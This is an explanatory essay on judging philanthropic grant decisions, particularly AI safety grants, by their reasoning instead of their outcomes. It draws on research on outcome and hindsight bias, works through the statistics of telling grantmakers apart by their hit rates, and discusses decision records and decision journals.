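# Judging grant decisions by the quality of their reasoning rather than their outcomes

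## What does it mean to judge a grant by its reasoning?

A grantmaker is a person or fund that decides which projects receive philanthropic money. People can judge a grantmaker's choices by what the funded projects achieve, or by whether the reasons for each choice were sound when the grant was made. Judging the reasons is attractive when results are late, rare or impossible to measure. Philanthropic funding for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, faces all three problems.

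Suppose a researcher asks a fund for a year's salary to pursue an idea. The fund has to judge the researcher's ability and the idea, and guess what would happen if it said no. The researcher might find the money elsewhere, or drop the project and take another job. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed, wrote that its grant decisions rely on "uncertain, subjective judgments" about such matters. The grant rationale is whatever the fund writes down to support its decision.

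### Good decisions with bad results

Because these judgments are uncertain, a careful decision can end badly and a careless one can end well. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now advises companies, explains this with traffic lights in the Awesome at Your Job podcast episode *Making Better Decisions by Thinking in Bets with Annie Duke*. Drivers who run a red light sometimes get through safely, she says, but nobody thinks this makes running it a good decision. Another car can also hit a driver who crosses on green.

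A grant decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four cases. The labels below come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians by Mark Otto in Amstat News. The example grants are imaginary.

| Decision | Result | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Deserved win | A fund reads a researcher's earlier papers, hears out two critics and pays for a year's work on a method of testing AI systems. Other laboratories adopt the method. |
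| Good | Bad | Bad beat | The fund makes the same checks and the same grant. The researcher falls ill in the third month and publishes nothing. |
| Bad | Good | Dumb luck | A fund pays a friend of its director without opening the proposal. The friend happens to have a fine idea, and it works. |
| Bad | Bad | Just deserts | A fund pays the director's friend, again without opening the proposal. The plan repeats an experiment that other people have already tried without success, and it fails again. |

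Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices that the process was flawed, and they then repeat it. He also admits it can be hard to tell which case one is in. He recalls the early years of a system for setting American duck-hunting seasons, which used a statistical model to recommend rules and updated the model with the results. In a dry year with few ducks, the model still recommended generous hunting. The technical team went along, mainly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and found out afterwards that none of the regulatory teams had used the full allowance. Otto leaves open whether the team decided well or got lucky.

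Poker players use the term "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. Duke (2018) popularised the term in *Thinking in Bets* with an example from American football. In the 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind with 26 seconds left and the ball one yard from the line. Everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to have a player run with it. He called for a pass, New England intercepted it, and Seattle lost. Headlines the next day described it as the worst call in Super Bowl history. Duke defends the call on the odds. Opponents had intercepted about 2% of passes from that position over the previous fifteen seasons, and none of 66 that season. If nobody had caught the pass, Seattle would still have had two more attempts. Had a Seattle player caught it, she argues, the same newspapers would have called Carroll brilliant for the same decision. The pass may not have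 been the best play available, but the interception does not settle whether it was.

The idea is much older than the poker term. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the French logician Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people blame someone for bad effects that came about by chance. In the twentieth century, separating decisions from their outcomes became basic to decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, coined the field's name, according to *Engineering Good Decisions* (OR/MS Today, 2026). The trade magazine CU Management reports that Howard defined a good decision as a logical one given the decision-maker's own uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one that people value. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision under uncertainty is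 a bet, so anyone judging it should look at the stakes and the odds. He thought this point elementary. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that people accept it but still rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, an error psychologists call outcome bias.

Edwards's mention of stakes matters for philanthropy. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of American transport officials, describes the correct play in poker as the one with the highest chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%. This works when every option carries the same prize, but when the prizes differ, the better bet may be one that usually loses.

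### Hits-based giving

In the April 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving", Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. To explain the policy, he compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A tenth of 5,000 is 500, so the two have the same expected value, which is the average result over many such grants, and Open Philanthropy would regard them as equally promising. If the second grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, its expected value would be 600 and it would be the better grant, despite the same 90% chance of failure.

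Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. Karnofsky compares it to venture capital and gives historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, the great rise in crop yields in poor countries. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He concedes that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the funders who succeeded and nobody has counted the failures behind each success. He replies that he did not pick them from a huge field.

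Hits-based giving also requires a funder to drop several habits that outsiders normally associate with careful funding. The funder does not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and this last point matters for any scheme that audits written reasons. Karnofsky predicts that outsiders will often see such grants as poor decisions based on thin evidence. He also says that real overconfidence would be extremely harmful, and that knowing how one might be wrong is central to the work. So a well-judged long shot and a reckless one can look much the same from outside when the grant is made, and a few years later each will most likely have failed. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to judge how much the funder knew and how well it had thought about its doubts.

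Open Philanthropy announced on 18 November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The 2016 essay is still on the organisation's site. Coefficient Giving has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion, and it has funded AI safety since 2015.

### Why results say little about AI safety grants

In some fields a funder can measure what it is trying to change. Coefficient Giving, which also works on lead poisoning, cites the case of Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. The food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. Funders trying to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe have no comparable way to measure it.

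Grants are hard to judge by their outcomes partly because those outcomes can take a long time to appear. Coefficient Giving describes the risks from technologies such as AI as usually "uncertain, distant, and imposed on others", and Karnofsky thinks philanthropists are well placed to support work that may take many decades to have an effect. Successes are also rare if the hits-based picture is right, so a grantmaker may make sound decisions for years without a large one.

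It is also hard to tell which outcomes a grant caused. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a training course on decisions, points out that managers see the results of the option they chose and almost never those of the option they rejected. Grantmakers have the same problem. If a researcher they funded publishes an important paper, they don't know whether the researcher would have written it with other funding. If an AI company later changes how it tests its systems, the paper may have been one of dozens of influences.

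The last difficulty is specific to work on prevention. If twenty years pass without an AI catastrophe, the grant may have helped, other people's work may have prevented one, or the danger may never have been as great as the funder feared. A catastrophe would be almost as hard to interpret, because a good grant can lower a risk without removing it.

Some results of a grant are visible within a year or two, such as a researcher finishing a training programme or a paper being published. Coefficient Giving says that when a final goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals like these, along with qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. AI safety funders could do the same. But a paper can appear on schedule without reducing any risk, so someone should also check the reasoning behind counting papers.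 Financial pressure alone won't correct a mistake in that reasoning. A company that makes no profit eventually closes, as Coefficient Giving notes in explaining why philanthropy has "poor feedback loops", but a foundation that chooses badly can carry on for as long as its donors are willing.

### Auditing a decision

A story in *Thinking in Bets* illustrates what examining the reasons involves. A chief executive told Duke that his worst decision of the year was firing his company's president. The search for a successor had gone badly and sales were falling. She asked how he had made the decision. The company had compared its performance with its competitors' and hired a coach to work on the president's weaknesses. When coaching failed, it considered splitting the job in two but rejected the idea for stated reasons. It also had reason to believe it could recruit someone better. Duke asked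 the other executives in the room about the decision, and all agreed that it had been reasonable given what the company knew.

This was a small process audit, which is a later review of whether a decision was well reasoned, given what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time. A fund that never called an applicant's last employer, for example, can't excuse its decision by saying it didn't know what the employer would have told it. In a fuller audit, the reviewer would do a premise check, taking each stated reason in turn and asking whether it was true and whether the fund could have known.

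The weakness in Duke's version was that the group heard only the chief executive's recollection of his reasons, given after he knew how things had gone, and had nothing to compare it with. Anyone trying to recall an old state of mind is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was more predictable than it was. The chief executive had convinced himself that he should have seen the trouble coming. The remedy is a decision record, a dated rationale that the grantmaker writes when making the decision and does not change afterward. It includes the grantmaker's premises, doubts and predictions so that someone can check them later. Amstat News similarly recommends a decision journal for personal choices and a shared log for projects, because people must track what they knew and when they knew it.

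An auditor also needs some idea of what makes a decision good. The National Academies define a good decision as one that fits the facts and the decision maker's values, works in practice, and leaves room to change course when new information arrives. Most of what a process audit can check concerns the facts. A grant could meet the factual criterion and still be a poor use of a donor's money if the donor cares about something else.

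A process audit, which examines a funder's decision to pay for a programme, is easy to confuse with a process evaluation, a standard tool of charities and governments. Colorado State University's *What Is a Process Evaluation?* (2025) defines a process evaluation as an examination of how an organisation runs a programme and whether it carries out the activities it planned. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, adds the questions of whether the design is working and why some parts work better than others. One sample question in FHI 360's *Process Evaluation*, part of a toolkit for food banks, is whether teachers deliver every part of a lesson as intended. A food bank might teach its nutrition classes exactly as planned, and so do well in a process evaluation, but an auditor would still find fault with the grant if the funder had never asked whether anyone in the neighbourhood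 wanted the classes.

### Faster, and fairer to whom

The main arguments for judging AI safety grants by their reasoning are that the feedback comes faster than waiting for results and that it is fairer.

Reasons can often be checked sooner than outcomes. Suppose a fund justifies a grant by saying that nobody else will pay for the project and that the applicant already has the method working on a small AI model. A reviewer can test both statements within weeks by writing to other funders and trying out the code. It may take a decade to become clear whether the project made AI any safer, if it ever does. But quick feedback on reasons is useful only if better reasons tend to lead to better grants, which is an empirical question.

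What counts as fair differs for grantmakers, applicants, grantees and donors. Grantmakers do not want to be blamed for bad luck, so they should not take credit for good luck either. Rejected applicants may gain the most from having decisions judged by their reasoning, because a project that never starts usually produces no result that could prove the refusal wrong, and only the reasons can be examined. When a grantee's project fails, the next funder has less cause to hold it against them if the first fund wrote down at the outset that failure was likely. Donors want to know whether their money is being handled carefully long before the results are in, but they gave it to change something. They may not feel fairly treated if the fund has excellent reasons on file but no results after twenty years.

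## What can a grant's outcome tell us about the decision?

Donors who have waited years for a grant's results will want to learn from them, and sometimes the results are evidence of how well the grantmaker chose. But outcome bias also leads people to rate a decision higher or lower because of results that provide no such evidence.

### One decision, two endings

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students were to judge only the decision and "the quality of thinking that went into it". In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation.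 His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died from it.

The physician had the same information in both versions. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, students rated the successes 0.70 points higher than the failures. The true effect may well be larger, because every student saw both versions of each case and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still rated the successes higher, as did all four students who thought they had ignored the endings.

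A student might have suspected that the physician knew something the story left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles in their third experiment and told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided every result. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they still rated him higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Grantmakers can likewise expect harsher judgment when an applicant they rejected goes on to succeed with someone else's money.

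In the fifth experiment, 111 students on Baron's course in decision-making read about a fellow student who drew cards for money on behalf of them both, with red cards winning. One deck was half red. The other, a "mystery deck", held an unknown share of red cards. In two of the four versions, the fellow student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck holds few red ones, and makes less sense after a red card. Yet on the whole readers preferred the person who switched after a red card and won again. When both draws had won, 13 readers became more willing to let this person choose for them again and one became less willing. When both draws had lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

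These were small samples of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, having published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each person read only one version, as someone judging a real decision would. The physician's choice scored 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient himself made the choice, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Another 2023 study, *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, found an effect of d = 0.73 among 409 people.

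Aiyer and colleagues departed from the original on one point that matters for grants. They asked everyone whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still showed the bias, with a d of 0.64, though in so small a group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The average answer was above 4. Most of the online participants saw nothing wrong with using outcomes, whereas most of the Pennsylvania students had accepted that outcomes were irrelevant but were influenced by them anyway. If donors and journalists think as the online participants did, a fund that wants them to set results aside will first have to persuade them that they should.

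The replication covered only one medical story, and participants had to answer a question about the ending before they could give a rating. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have drawn participants' attention to the ending and enlarged the effect.

### Hindsight bias and the pull of the ending

Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of how likely a failure was. A reviewer with outcome bias may estimate that probability correctly and still mark the decision down because the grant failed. The two errors can add up, but they need different remedies.

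The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. People read short accounts of events and estimated how likely various endings had been. Some of them knew the ending and had to guess what people who did not know it would say. Their guesses for that ending were too high. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they considered relevant. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism".

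Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT, an academic initiative for reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications, and its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants in 2021, succeeded, and the other two failed. According to FORRT, the same 2021 team also replicated a related 1977 experiment on how surprising people find research results, with 608 participants and an effect size of d = 0.40. The evidence for hindsight bias in its original laboratory form is therefore weaker than the evidence for outcome bias, although the physicians described below showed both.

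Baron and Hershey mainly suspected that people mark down a decision whose odds they know because they overextend a sound rule of thumb, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions. They also suspected salience. Someone who reads that a patient died thinks first of the risk of death, and that argument stays prominent even when they try to look at the decision afresh. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate the importance of each argument for and against a decision. The students gave more weight to the arguments for an operation when it had succeeded and a physician had chosen it, but success had no such effect when the patient had made the choice or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy and concluded that salience accounts for part of the bias at most. Some participants in the fourth experiment seem to have believed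 that luck is a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

A written forecast that a project has a 10% chance of success guards against hindsight bias but not against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students were told the 8% death rate and still rated the physician lower after a bad outcome. A record of the reasoning may help more than the number alone. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when the experimenters drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

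### Experienced judges

We might expect professionals to do better than students, especially when reviewing decisions in their own field. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors routinely look back at cases that went wrong.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each case was randomly given a good ending, a bad ending or none. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of the physicians who read no ending rated the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who read a good ending and 44% of those who read a bad one. The physicians also estimated how likely a bad result had been, answering on average 15% with no ending, 20% after a good one and 32% after a bad one, so they showed both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

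A good ending could also raise ratings of poor care. In the case with the worst care, which concerned chest pain, 8% of physicians who read no ending called the care adequate, compared with 24% of those who read a good ending. Years of clinical experience made no difference. The exception was a headache case with excellent care, where the ending had no effect on the ratings. Plaum and colleagues repeat a suggestion from an earlier American study that the bias may be stronger where the care is open to criticism. Speculative grants are nearly always open to criticism, because the funder has gone ahead without strong evidence.

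The experiment closest to a process audit is van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues' *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025). They asked 62 medical supervisors in the Netherlands to grade the diagnostic reasoning of trainee doctors in six invented cases. In each case the trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering a plausible alternative. One trainee, for example, treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. In half the cases each supervisor read, the patient recovered, and in the other half the patient turned out to have the condition the trainee had missed. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient had the missed condition. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average grade for the same reasoning changed from a pass to a fail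 with the patient's outcome.

The supervisors also wrote comments, of which about 97% concerned the steps the trainee had taken and hardly any mentioned the result. After a bad ending they made more criticisms, an average of 2.35 against 1.80. When the researchers asked them to grade again after writing the comments, the grades did not change. If a fund commissions an audit from people who know how its grants turned out, the results could therefore shift the verdict even if the review covers the process in detail and never mentions them.

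The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports that experienced pilots rated the same flying decisions lower when they ended badly. Studies of real organisations point the same way, though less conclusively. *Outcome bias in managerial decisions* (van Ours, 2026) examined football managers who lost their jobs mid-season in Europe's five biggest leagues between 2017 and 2025, and found that clubs reacted mostly to recent match results and not to indicators of how well the team had been playing. Aiyer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which journal reviewers received one of two versions of a forged paper, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported none. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. Of the groups studied in this literature, these reviewers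 are probably the most similar to grantmakers, because they judge research plans and methods as part of their work.

The evidence on grantmakers themselves is less direct. *Understanding risk tolerance in grantmaking*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that regret and money already spent affect grantmakers' choices. It warns that foundations may be too timid at first and then stay too long with risky strategies that no longer look likely to work. This is a related weakness, but the article does not test whether grantmakers rate the same decision differently after different results.

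People who expect to be judged by results may also choose differently in the first place. In nine experiments, *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) found that people would pay more to raise a high chance of success than to raise a low one by the same amount, for example from 80% to 90% rather than from 10% to 20%. Lewis and Simmons explain that people look ahead to how they will feel about having paid, and they feel better if they end up winning, whether or not the payment made the difference. A funder with this habit would undervalue work on problems that will probably end badly whatever it does. The habit would not put the funder off large prizes, though, since people in the ninth experiment preferred a small increase in the chance of a large reward to a large increase in the chance of a small one.

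### When results are fair evidence

It can still be rational to look at results. Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information, which only the decision-maker had when deciding; judge information, which only the evaluator has later and which usually includes the result; and joint information, which both have. In their experiments there was no actor information, because the reader knew everything the physician knew, so the reader could learn nothing more about the decision from the result.

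Evaluators seldom know everything the funder knew. Suppose a donor knows only that a fund paid for a project and that the project collapsed when the researcher abandoned it. The fund may have known that the researcher had abandoned two earlier projects. The donor cannot see this, but a collapse is more likely if such warning signs existed than if they did not, so the donor may reasonably think a little worse of the decision. Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning. They say that when someone knows only that a result was bad, a badly made decision is a reasonable first guess, and they give space shuttle accidents as an example. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

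A decision record turns actor information into joint information. Once an auditor can read what the fund knew and what worried it, the outcome tells the auditor less about the quality of the decision. Outcomes can still help check the record itself. If a fund's projects keep failing for reasons that its records never mention, its staff are either missing the warning signs or not writing them down, and an auditor should find out which. Outsiders have better grounds for judging a funder by its results when it keeps few records, as Karnofsky's approach allows.

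Psychologists have disagreed about how strictly to apply this test. John Hershey and Jonathan Baron objected in 1992 that some studies of judgment by outcomes had not shown it to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study the habit without settling whether it is an error. The objection applies to findings such as those on football managers, because a club's directors may learn something about a manager from a run of defeats, but not to the experiments in which every reader had all the facts.

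People can also learn from results about future decisions of the same kind. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who does not know what share of the deck is red can learn about it by drawing cards, but someone who already knows that half the cards are red, and who puts each card back after drawing it, learns nothing from any draw. So one failed grant is almost no evidence about whether that grant was a mistake, but a hundred grants of one type, such as salaries for people moving into AI safety research, can show how often that type succeeds. This requires enough decisions that are similar enough to count as draws from one deck.

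### How many grants it takes

A simple example can show how many grants are enough to tell a better grantmaker from a weaker one. Suppose 5% of the weaker grantmaker's grants become large successes, or hits, compared with 10% of the better one's. A donor picks one of the two at random, without knowing which, and looks at one of that person's grants.

The better grantmaker fails 90% of the time and the weaker one 95%. If the grant failed, the probability that the donor has picked the better one therefore falls from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 48.6%. If the grant was a hit, the probability rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 66.7%. A hit is much stronger evidence than a failure because the better grantmaker has hits twice as often as the weaker one but fails almost as often. Each hit doubles the odds in favour of the better grantmaker, while each failure multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.95, or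 about 0.947, so it takes about thirteen failures to cancel one hit.

Twenty grants might fill a year or more of a grantmaker's work. The table shows what the donor could conclude from them.

| Hits in 20 grants | How often the weaker grantmaker gets this | How often the better one gets this | Probability that this is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 27.0% | 42% |
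| 2 | 18.9% | 28.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 19.0% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 13.3% | 89% |

After twenty failures in a row, there is still a one-in-four chance that the donor is looking at the better grantmaker. Only the result in the last row comes close to showing which grantmaker it is, and even the better one gets that result only about one time in eight.

In a December 2007 comment on the charity evaluator GiveWell's blog, Carl Shulman suggested evaluating projects afterwards and firing programme officers based on the results. Suppose a foundation with equal numbers of both kinds of grantmaker fired everyone who had no hit in 20 grants. It would lose 36% of the weaker ones and 12% of the better ones, or one better grantmaker for every three weaker ones. The better ones would then make up 58% of the remaining staff, up from 50%. The rule does some good, but nearly two-thirds of the weaker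 grantmakers would keep their jobs.

To compare two grantmakers properly, the donor would need a statistical test. A common standard tolerates a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction, the number of grants needed from each person is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 340.

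The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The middle bracket measures how much the two people's results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference between their hit rates. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in AI safety, has made more than 820. If two people had split them equally, there would be enough for one such comparison, with about 140 left over.

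The number of grants needed to tell two grantmakers apart depends heavily on their hit rates. If the better one had a hit rate of 20% and the other 5%, about 57 grants each would be enough. When successes are common, a doubling of the hit rate is easier to detect, and telling 40% from 80% takes about 16 grants each. Results are also good at identifying a grantmaker who never succeeds. If a grantmaker's hit rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the probability that it is 10% falls to 11% after 20 failures with no successes, and below 1% after 44. A fund that has made several hundred grants without a success cannot reasonably blame bad luck, provided that its hits would have been visible by now.

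### Very large successes and long waits

So far we have counted every hit equally, but hits-based giving assumes that some are worth much more than others, which makes results much harder to interpret. Suppose nine hits in ten are worth one unit and the tenth is worth 100. The large hits then supply 92% of the total value, so a donor who cares about total impact mainly needs to know how often each grantmaker produces one. The better grantmaker averages one large hit per 100 grants, and the weaker one averages one per 200. To tell these rates apart by the same test, the donor would need about 3,700 grants from each. After 100 grants, the better grantmaker has a 37% chance of having no large hits, and the weaker one has a 39% chance of having at least one.

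The donor could go back to counting all hits, which needs only 340 grants from each grantmaker, but would then have to assume that both grantmakers' hits are equally likely to be large. This may be false, because one may be good at picking solid, modest projects and the other at spotting the rare project that changes a field.

Venture capital, which Karnofsky uses as his model for hits-based giving, is a real example. In *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, Korteweg and Sørensen (2017) found that private equity firms, which invest other people's money in companies through a series of funds, differ in skill. The top quarter of firms have expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter. Yet the results of venture capital firms are mostly luck, and an investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify the top quarter with reasonable certainty.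 A firm that raised a fund every three years would need about 75 years to build that record. These investors also have advantages that AI safety donors lack, since each fund holds many companies and there is an agreed way to measure financial returns.

A large group of results can show that skill exists without showing who has it. Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues (2016) compared the returns of institutions that invest in private equity with the returns they would have earned by picking funds at random. The real returns varied more than chance would produce, so some institutions must be better at choosing than others. Korteweg and Sørensen think investors have begun asking about a firm's internal processes, its staff's incentives and how it finds its deals because good firms are hard to identify from returns. These investors examine how decisions are made even though they have far better outcome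 data than any AI safety donor.

Korteweg and Sørensen also found that 44% of the apparent consistency in firms' returns was spurious, because a firm's successive funds overlap in time and the same market conditions affect their returns together. Grant outcomes can be correlated too. If a fund backs fifteen projects on one approach to AI safety and the approach proves mistaken, all fifteen fail for the same reason, and a reviewer who counts fifteen separate failures overstates the evidence. The figure of 340 assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, so the real number could be much higher.

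Delay makes the comparison harder because some hits may not have appeared when the reviewer looks. If only half have appeared, the visible hit rates are 2.5% and 5%, and the number of grants needed from each person rises from 340 to about 710. The reviewer could wait for the remaining hits, but a grantmaker who makes 30 grants a year needs more than eleven years to make 340. If the last of those grants take a decade to show their effects, the comparison is ready after about 21 years. By then the grantmaker may have retired, and in a field that changes as fast as AI, the early grants may have little in common with the ones a fund is considering.

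A donor who wants to judge grant decisions sooner needs evidence that arrives more often than hits do. Grantmakers can provide some of it by predicting smaller, earlier events, such as whether a grantee will finish a paper within a year. A single grant can produce several of these checkable predictions.

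## What should be written down before the money goes out?

A prediction helps to judge a grantmaker only if the grantmaker cannot revise it later, even by accident. Such accidents are likely because people misremember their earlier predictions as closer to what happened, which is one form of hindsight bias (Groß and Bayen, 2021, *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*).

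People's memories of their own predictions can shift only slightly after they learn the result. Li, Guo and Hwang (2025), in *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, questioned 84 players from two Korean university football teams an hour before the teams met. Every player expected his own side to win and gave his confidence as a percentage. Four days later, the researchers asked the players to recall their predictions. The winners remembered being about one percentage point more confident than they had been. Among the losers, those who had played remembered being three points less confident, while the memories of those who had sat on the bench barely changed. A grantmaker, however, may have to look back over several years and remember reasons as well as a number.

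A decision record avoids this problem only if nobody edits it. The grantmaker can put anything learned later in a separate, dated note.

### Reasons that someone else can check

Reviewers can't check some of the reasons grantmakers give. In 2019 one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants to three researchers for almost identical reasons. He found their research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. Both statements may have been true, but nobody else could test them. He also wrote that researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, would assess the quality of the work, and a reviewer could ask MIRI whether they had. He disclosed that he had founded a company with one of the three, which a reviewer would want to know and might not discover alone.

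The most useful things to record are the premises that, if false, would lead the fund to refuse the grant or pay less. For example, another manager in the same round doubted that a doctoral student's line of research would lead to much. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not such a large one, without the endorsement of other researchers whose judgment he trusted. A reviewer of that grant therefore knows to check the endorsement first.

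A grantmaker should also list the options it turned down, because a good grant can still be worse than an alternative. Beer and Coffman (2014), in *How Shortcuts Cut Us Short*, a guide for foundations, advise staff to bring their boards several options with the trade-offs of each. They warn that staff who have spent a year on one plan tend to present a polished package and rehearse answers to every challenge, so doubts stay hidden until later. They also recommend stating what nobody knows about the problem and the proposed solution, and writing a brief note of each key decision and the reasons for it.

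Recorded doubts should be specific to the grant. "Research is uncertain" fits any proposal, so it can't turn out to be right or wrong about this one. To find specific doubts, Beer and Coffman suggest assigning someone to argue against the proposal, and they think it works especially well to have the proposal's strongest supporter switch sides halfway through the meeting. If a manager still disagrees at the end, the record should include the disagreement and the reasons for it. Otherwise a split decision will look unanimous a year later, and the fund can't check whether its dissenters tend to be right.

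The deciders should also write down what would change their minds, which is easier to do before the money is spent. Beer and Coffman describe how foundations keep paying for disappointing projects, particularly when the people who chose the project also decide whether to continue it. A condition such as "stop if there is no working draft after four months" gives those people something to hold themselves to. Finally, the deciders should record their predictions, each with a probability and a deadline.

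### The decision journal

Individuals have kept records like this for much longer than funds have. Peter Drucker's *Managing Oneself* (1999) advises writing down the expected result of every key decision and comparing it with the actual result nine or twelve months later, a practice he called feedback analysis. Drucker had done this for 15 to 20 years and was surprised every time. He learned, for example, that he understood technical people, such as engineers and accountants, intuitively but had less rapport with generalists. He traced the method to a fourteenth-century German theologian and said John Calvin and Ignatius of Loyola took it up some 150 years later.

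Drucker's version records the expected result but not the reasons for expecting it. Someone who succeeded by luck would see that the result matched the expectation and learn the wrong lesson. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin*, an interview extract, the investment strategist recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to buy a cheap notebook and keep track of decisions. Mauboussin says investors should write down what they expect and why, and perhaps how they feel. His example is a stock that goes up for reasons very different from the ones the buyer had in mind. A grant could also succeed for reasons the fund didn't foresee, such as when nobody reads a researcher's paper but the researcher later does excellent work in a government job.

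*Keeping A Decision Journal*, from the Alliance for Decision Education, attributes much the same advice to Kahneman as a direct quotation, but the wording is so close to Mauboussin's retelling that it may be Mauboussin's own.

The fullest template is in Farnam Street's *Decision Journal*. It has eight entries: the situation, the problem, the variables that govern it, the complications, the alternatives and why the writer rejected them, the range of possible outcomes, the expected outcome with reasons and probabilities, and the time of day together with the writer's physical and mental state. The site recommends wording that an eight-year-old could understand, since vague terms let people reinterpret what they meant.

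None of these advocates cites a trial showing that people who keep a journal make better decisions. Drucker relies on his own experience, and the others rely mainly on the argument from hindsight bias. That argument is a good reason to think a journal gives an accurate picture of past thinking, but it doesn't show that people then make better decisions.

The closest randomised trial had a discouraging result. Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (2024), in *Decision Advisor*, tested their organisation's online tool, which leads people through listing options, looking for missing information, considering biases and estimating the value of each option. Of 381 people with a real decision to make, 176 used the tool and 205 only stated the decision, the number of options and their preferred choice. When later asked how satisfied they were and how much regret they felt, the tool's users averaged 2.0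 for satisfaction minus regret, and the others averaged 2.38. The users had become more confident while using the tool, but they were more likely to say afterward that they had put the decision off for too long.

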